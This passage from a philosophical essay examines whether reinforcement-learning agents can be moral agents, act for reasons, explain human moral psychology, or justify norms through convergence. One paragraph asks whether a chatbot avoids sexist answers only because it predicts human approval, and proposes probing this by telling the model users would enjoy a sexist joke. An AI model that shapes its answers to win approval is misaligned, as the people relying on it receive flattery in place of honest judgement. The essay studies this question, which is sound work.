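The conclusion is easier to reach if being a moral agent requires very little. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a definition by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who count something as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. The delivery robot qualifies. Knoks and Slavkovik treat the definition as a stipulation, but a useful one, because even very simple machines can hurt or help people. However, a robot that only caused harm would also qualify, so the definition tells us which systems we can assess morally but not how competent they are.

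To make such assessments more precise, Knoks and Slavkovik turn to *metanormative theory*, the branch of philosophy that studies concepts common to morality, self-interest and other standards. They concentrate on four families of concepts:

- *Deontic* concepts, such as right, wrong and required, give a verdict on an action.
- *Evaluative* concepts, such as good, bad and better, come in degrees.
- *Fittingness* concepts concern whether a response gets things right. Giving money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying is fitting. Giving it because most doctors have brown eyes is not.
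- *Reasons* are facts that count for or against an action.

They then ask which concepts apply to which parts of a reinforcement-learning system. They argue that morality comes in only if the system has a separate moral reward function. For the robot, this function might give −2 for entering the flowers and 0 for anything else.

| Part of the system | Concepts that apply | Example |
|---|---|---|
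| An action in a given state | Deontic, evaluative, fittingness | Stepping onto the pavement is right if the morally best policy includes it |
| A policy | Deontic, evaluative, fittingness | Keeping off the flowers is the best policy by the moral reward |
| A reward | Evaluative, reasons | The loss of 2 counts against entering the flowers |

Knoks and Slavkovik criticise a Pac-Man system by Noothigattu and colleagues for mixing moral and non-moral rewards. The system learned one policy from the game's points and another from demonstrations of the desired behaviour, then switched between them. The rewards behind the second policy combined game points with moral penalties, so Knoks and Slavkovik see no principled basis for calling any of the system's behaviour moral. This seems too strict, because an outsider can still judge by ordinary moral standards that an agent behaved well. A designer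 can also easily meet the requirement for a separate moral reward with a terrible reward function, as Cake or Death showed. In this analysis, "moral" can only mean moral by the standard that the designer wrote down.

Their more serious objection is that a reward is a single number, whereas an action usually has several reasons for and against it, of different kinds. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner and, on the way, sees a child drowning. Saving the child is clearly right, but the promise still counts, so the rescuer should apologise to the friend. Suppose a designer gives 100 for the rescue and −5 for the broken promise. The total is 95, the same as for a rescue worth 95 with no promise broken. An agent that received only the total could not learn from it that it should apologise in the first case but not the second.

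Using a separate reward for each moral consideration partly solves this. Knoks and Slavkovik credit later work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues with doing so, but object that it ranks the considerations in a fixed order. Saving a child's life matters more than keeping a promise to have dinner, but keeping a serious promise may matter more than giving a child a small benefit. With a fixed ranking, the designer has to choose one order for both situations.

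Their own account of fittingness has a similar weakness. They suggest that an action is a fitting response for a reinforcement-learning agent if it belongs to the best policy. But someone who gives money because people are dying and someone who gives it because of brown eyes may act identically, and would then follow the same policy. The definition then loses the distinction between these two people that made the concept of fittingness useful.

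### Could a learning agent act for reasons?

Semler considers the philosopher Patrick Butlin's argument that some reinforcement-learning systems already act for reasons. The argument depends on the distinction between model-free and model-based learners. A *model-free* learner stores how good each action is in each state, as the delivery robot does in its table. A *model-based* learner also stores what each action leads to, so it can compare whole sequences of actions before it chooses. Butlin argues that facts about where an action leads can count in its favour, given the learner's goal, and that a model-based learner uses these facts as reasons. Few of the agents in the experiments meet this standard, because Q-learning and PPO are both model-free.

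Semler replies that even if such a system acts for reasons, they are not moral reasons. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on people's rankings of its answers. Semler argues that if ChatGPT avoids sexist answers, it does so because people ranked them low, and that it would produce them if people had ranked them highly. Semler compares it to a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him.

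But this comparison assumes that we know what the model learned from the rankings. It may have learned to predict approval, or it may have learned to recognise and avoid insults, since both would earn much the same reward. Good behaviour alone is therefore too little evidence for either the unflattering explanation or the flattering one. The fact that different rankings would have produced a different model does not settle the question either, because a person raised differently would also have turned out differently. Semler replies that children eventually learn to reflect critically on what they were taught. This would be an important difference if models could not do the same, but Semler's evidence comes from much older models than today's.

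A tester could help distinguish concern about an insult from prediction of approval by telling the model that its users would enjoy a sexist joke. A model that only predicted approval should then be more likely to tell one. A refusal would be better evidence of concern, unless the model had simply learned to refuse every request that mentions sexism.

Another response is to build reasons into the agent from the start. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes an agent that has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People may be standing on the bridge, where a collision would knock them into the river, and others may already have fallen in and will drown unless the agent rescues them. The agent stores its reasons as defeasible rules, like those of Pac-Man's supervisor:

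- If somebody is in the water, there is an obligation to rescue them.
- If somebody is on the bridge, there is an obligation not to push them off.

At first, the agent may know neither rule and walk past a drowning person. A "moral judge", which could be a group of people with a stake in the system, then tells the agent that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds the rule. It can learn which obligation takes priority in the same way, when it cannot fulfil both. Separate parts of the program turn obligations into behaviour. A filter can block moves that would push someone off the bridge, while a neural network learns how to carry out a rescue.

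This answers part of Knoks and Slavkovik's objection, because the agent's reasons are facts about people and the program does not add them up. It also makes the agent's choices easier to explain. If the agent abandons the package to attempt a rescue, the rule about drowning people contributed to the decision, whereas a model-free agent has only a higher number for one move than for another.

But the reasons are only as good as the judge. In the prototype, Dargasz used a fixed rule-based program as the judge, so the designer still supplied the moral content. Correct inference also doesn't guarantee a sensible result. Dargasz suggests that an agent is arguably reasoning soundly if it puts rescue first and pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. In this world, however, the person it pushes will also drown unless the agent gets back in time. A fixed priority between two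 rules ignores how likely each person is to die, and Dargasz discusses the neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a problem for the approach.

The agent also adds rules whether or not they are good. If the judge told it that people in the water were a reason to speed up, it would add that rule too. A competent person would ask why, and might conclude that the judge was mistaken.

### From artificial agents to human psychology

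Some researchers hope that learning agents will explain how people acquire morality. The argument might run:

1. Artificial agents can learn from reward to behave as norms require.
2. People have learning systems that work in a similar way.
3. These systems produce people's moral judgements.

The experiments with artificial agents support only the claim about artificial agents. Evidence about people has to come from psychology and neuroscience, and Cushman (2013) brings much of it together.

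The evidence for similar learning systems is strong. When researchers gave monkeys juice after a visual signal, certain neurons at first responded to the juice. Once the monkeys learned what the signal meant, the neurons responded to the signal instead, much as value spread back from the door to the delivery robot's earlier moves. Studies of people have found similar patterns, including for social rewards such as approval.

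An experiment with rats shows how model-free and model-based learning differ. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then lets it eat until it no longer wants food and puts it back in the cage. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing, as a model-free learner would, because the value it learned for pressing has not changed. Under other conditions it stops, as a model-based learner would, because it predicts that pressing will bring food it no longer wants. Rats therefore seem to have both systems.

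Cushman uses this distinction to explain a puzzle about trolley problems. Most people would divert a trolley onto a side track where it kills one person instead of five, but only a small minority would push someone in front of it to save five. On Cushman's account, a model-based system compares the outcomes and favours saving the five in both cases. A model-free system has attached a negative value to pushing people, because pushing usually led to tears or punishment, in the playground or in films, but flipping a switch has no such history. The refusal to push, which psychologists call a deontological judgement, would therefore resemble the rat's lever-pressing, since both come from the value attached to an action and not from its expected result.

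There is some direct evidence that actions have this kind of value. Cushman and colleagues asked people to perform harmless imitations of violence, such as hitting a plastic doll against a table. Doing this narrowed participants' blood vessels, a sign of aversion, more than watching someone else do it. They knew nobody would be hurt, so the expected outcome cannot easily explain the reaction. In another study, people who disliked such imitations were more likely to condemn sacrificing one person to save five, even when two years separated the tests.

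The weakest step is from aversion to moral judgement. Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, imagines Sam, who visits the same café every morning until an armed robber threatens the customers. Suppose Sam valued coffee there at 2 and the robbery at −50, with a learning rate of 0.3. The value of going to the café falls to 2 + 0.3 × (−50 − 2) = −13.6. Sam may never go back, but does not think it is wrong for others to go. The people who hit the doll were also averse to doing it, but presumably did not judge it immoral.

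Ayars suggests that moral condemnation requires something more, such as recognising that an act breaks a rule. In a hybrid account, people refuse to push because pushing violates a rule against intentional harm and also feels terrible. This fits the doll experiment, where people had the feeling but broke no rule. However, it makes Cushman's theory much less simple, since we would also have to explain where the rule came from. Rules could also explain the two-year correlation, because people who believe strongly in a rule against harm may dislike even pretending to break it.

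Haas (2019) argues that general mechanisms for assigning value could explain the evidence that people consider consequences, personal harm and other factors in moral judgement. Joshua May had used the same evidence to argue that moral judgement depends on inference from rules. In Cushman's theory, people can attach a value to something as abstract as "harm a person", and that value could serve much of the purpose of a rule. But such values do not explain why Sam's aversion to cafés remains a mere dislike while an aversion to harming people becomes a moral judgement.

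Ayars also objects that people's histories do not seem to predict their judgements. About 90 per cent of people condemn pushing, and children do so from the age of three. Boys use and watch more violence than girls, so one might expect them to have a stronger aversion to pushing. Yet in a study of 8,778 people, men were slightly more willing than women to accept this kind of sacrifice. Judgements differed little or not at all between cultures and levels of education, although exposure to violence varies a good deal.

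The comparison between boys and girls is less damaging to Cushman's account than it seems, because a model-free value is closer to an average than to a total. Suppose every push ends in an outcome worth −10, the learning rate is 0.3 and the value starts at zero. After n pushes, the value is −10 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ). It is −8.3 after five pushes and almost exactly −10 after fifty, so ten times as much experience makes little difference. Since the outcomes of pushing matter more than its frequency, a better test would compare children who usually got the toy by pushing with children who usually got into trouble. If both groups made the same judgements, that would count against Cushman's account. However, if almost everyone ends up with the same aversion, as this defence implies, the account is hard to distinguish from a theory on which people are born with it.

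Other details fit Cushman's account less well. People condemn pushing someone off a bridge with a long pole about as much as pushing them by hand, although few people have ever pushed anyone with a pole. Ayars suspects that they would also condemn a very light nudge if the person were standing at the edge, although light nudges rarely hurt anyone. Cushman can reply that people have attached the negative value to "harming someone" in general, but the more abstract the action, the less the explanation depends on anyone's own experience of pushing.

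In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flugge and colleagues (2020) tested which kind of learning people use when their actions can affect someone else, and found that model-free learning takes priority. This later evidence gives some support to the narrower claim that model-free learning helps people avoid causing harm. It does not show that such learning makes them think harm is wrong, which was Ayars's objection.

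The division between the two systems may also be too sharp. Burr and Keeling, in *Building machines that learn and think about morality*, warn against assuming that habit and reason correspond exactly to model-free and model-based learning. The philosopher Peter Railton defends a broader view of moral learning, in which people can learn rich models of the physical and social world from experience, and these models can shape quick intuitions as well as slow deliberation. On this view, someone who recoils from pushing might be responding to what a person willing to push would be like as a neighbour or colleague. If so, Ayars's objections to model-free learning would not count against learning accounts in general.

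Sam's case also helps to interpret the agents in the berry experiment. They avoided the taboo berries, as Sam avoids the café, but they also punished others for eating them. Punishing looks more like moral condemnation than avoiding does, but the agents received a reward of 35 points for it. If Sam received £35 for every café customer he reported, we would not conclude from his reports that he thought drinking coffee was wrong.

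### From a stable norm to a justified one

A more ambitious argument uses simulations to defend a norm:

1. Self-interested learners converge on the norm without anyone imposing it.
2. They would do so only if the norm benefited all of them.
3. A norm that benefits everyone is justified.

Convergence on a norm is often not fully spontaneous. The designers chose the taboos that the berry agents enforced, and rewarded the agents for enforcing them. The traffic signals in Puelma Touzel's model are a better example of spontaneous convergence, because drivers obey them out of self-interest alone. But the opposite rule, to go on red and stop on green, can also become stable in that model, so stability cannot make either rule right.

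Pointless rules can also become stable, as the taboo on the harmless berry did. The agents kept enforcing it after its benefit to the group had become doubtful, so agents' enforcement of a rule is poor evidence that it benefits them.

A norm can even leave some of the people who follow it worse off than having no norm. Suppose every driver belongs to an orange group or a green group, and each meeting at a crossing is between one of each. The payoffs are the same as in Puelma Touzel's model. Now suppose the custom is that green always stops for orange:

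- A green driver who stops gets 1, and one who goes gets 0, because orange is going.
- An orange driver who goes gets 3.5, and one who stops gets 3, because green is stopping.

Nobody gains by breaking the custom, so it is an equilibrium. But green drivers get 1 each time, while drivers without any signal or custom could average 2.33. The custom could also begin by accident. In this game, going is better against a driver who stops more than two thirds of the time, and stopping is better against one who stops less often. If green drivers happen to stop slightly more than two thirds of the time and orange drivers slightly less, orange drivers gain by going and green drivers by stopping, so the difference grows.

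Even a norm that benefited everyone would not be justified by that fact alone. The philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. "These learners converged on this norm" and "this norm makes everyone better off" are both claims about what is the case. To conclude that people ought to follow the norm, we also need a moral principle, for instance that people ought to follow norms that make everyone better off. This principle is plausible, but many people would add exceptions, such as norms that harm outsiders or animals. Simulations cannot test the principle, because their results only show what is the case.

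*Contractarians* defend a principle of this kind, holding that moral rules are those that self-interested people would agree to. But agents in a simulation can converge on a custom without agreeing to it. Green drivers stop because the alternative is a crash, and nobody asked them to accept the custom. If they could bargain, they might demand signals, which can give every driver about 2.63. Rawls's test, in which people choose without knowing their own place in society, would also favour signals, since the worst-off driver would then get about 2.63 instead of 1. The simulation can provide these payoffs, but a moral argument is needed to justify choosing rules without that knowledge.

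Hume's gap also affects arguments against a norm. According to Burr and Keeling, Joshua Greene and Peter Singer have argued that quick moral reactions respond to morally irrelevant features, as when people help someone suffering nearby but not someone suffering far away. Learning theory might explain this reaction, since people more often see the results of helping someone nearby. But the explanation discredits the reaction only if distance is morally irrelevant, a moral claim that Singer has to defend separately.

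Gillian Hadfield's view offers a different reply. If values are the equilibrium of a group's interactions, as she told Schmidt Sciences, it may be a mistake to look for a further standard that the equilibrium has to meet. Her account does not simply treat whatever is stable as right. She and her colleagues found that people were less likely to say that an outfit broke a rule against short sleeves than to say that it had short sleeves. She thinks people making a normative judgement may consider the fairness of their society and the stability of its institutions, as well as whether the facts fit the rule.

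Hadfield's fieldwork among the Turkana of Kenya shows that a group can also have standards for its own authorities. Turkana elders settle disputes, for example by ordering someone who stole a goat to pay three goats. Hadfield and her colleagues asked people whether they would help enforce such a ruling. If the elders had not announced their meeting in every village, which the rules require, people did not feel the same obligation to help. An equilibrium of this kind includes grounds for criticising a decision, which the berry agents' taboos did not.

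This helps with decisions that violate a group's own procedures, but leaves open what to say about unjust decisions that follow them. Suppose the elders of a town announce a meeting in every district, hear everyone who comes, and rule that green drivers must always stop for orange ones. Most people accept the ruling and help to enforce it, and no driver gains by defying it. Hadfield wants groups to remain open to changing their rules, so a green driver could ask for another meeting. But to persuade anyone there, the driver would have to explain what is wrong with the ruling, and could not truthfully say that it isn't the group's equilibrium.
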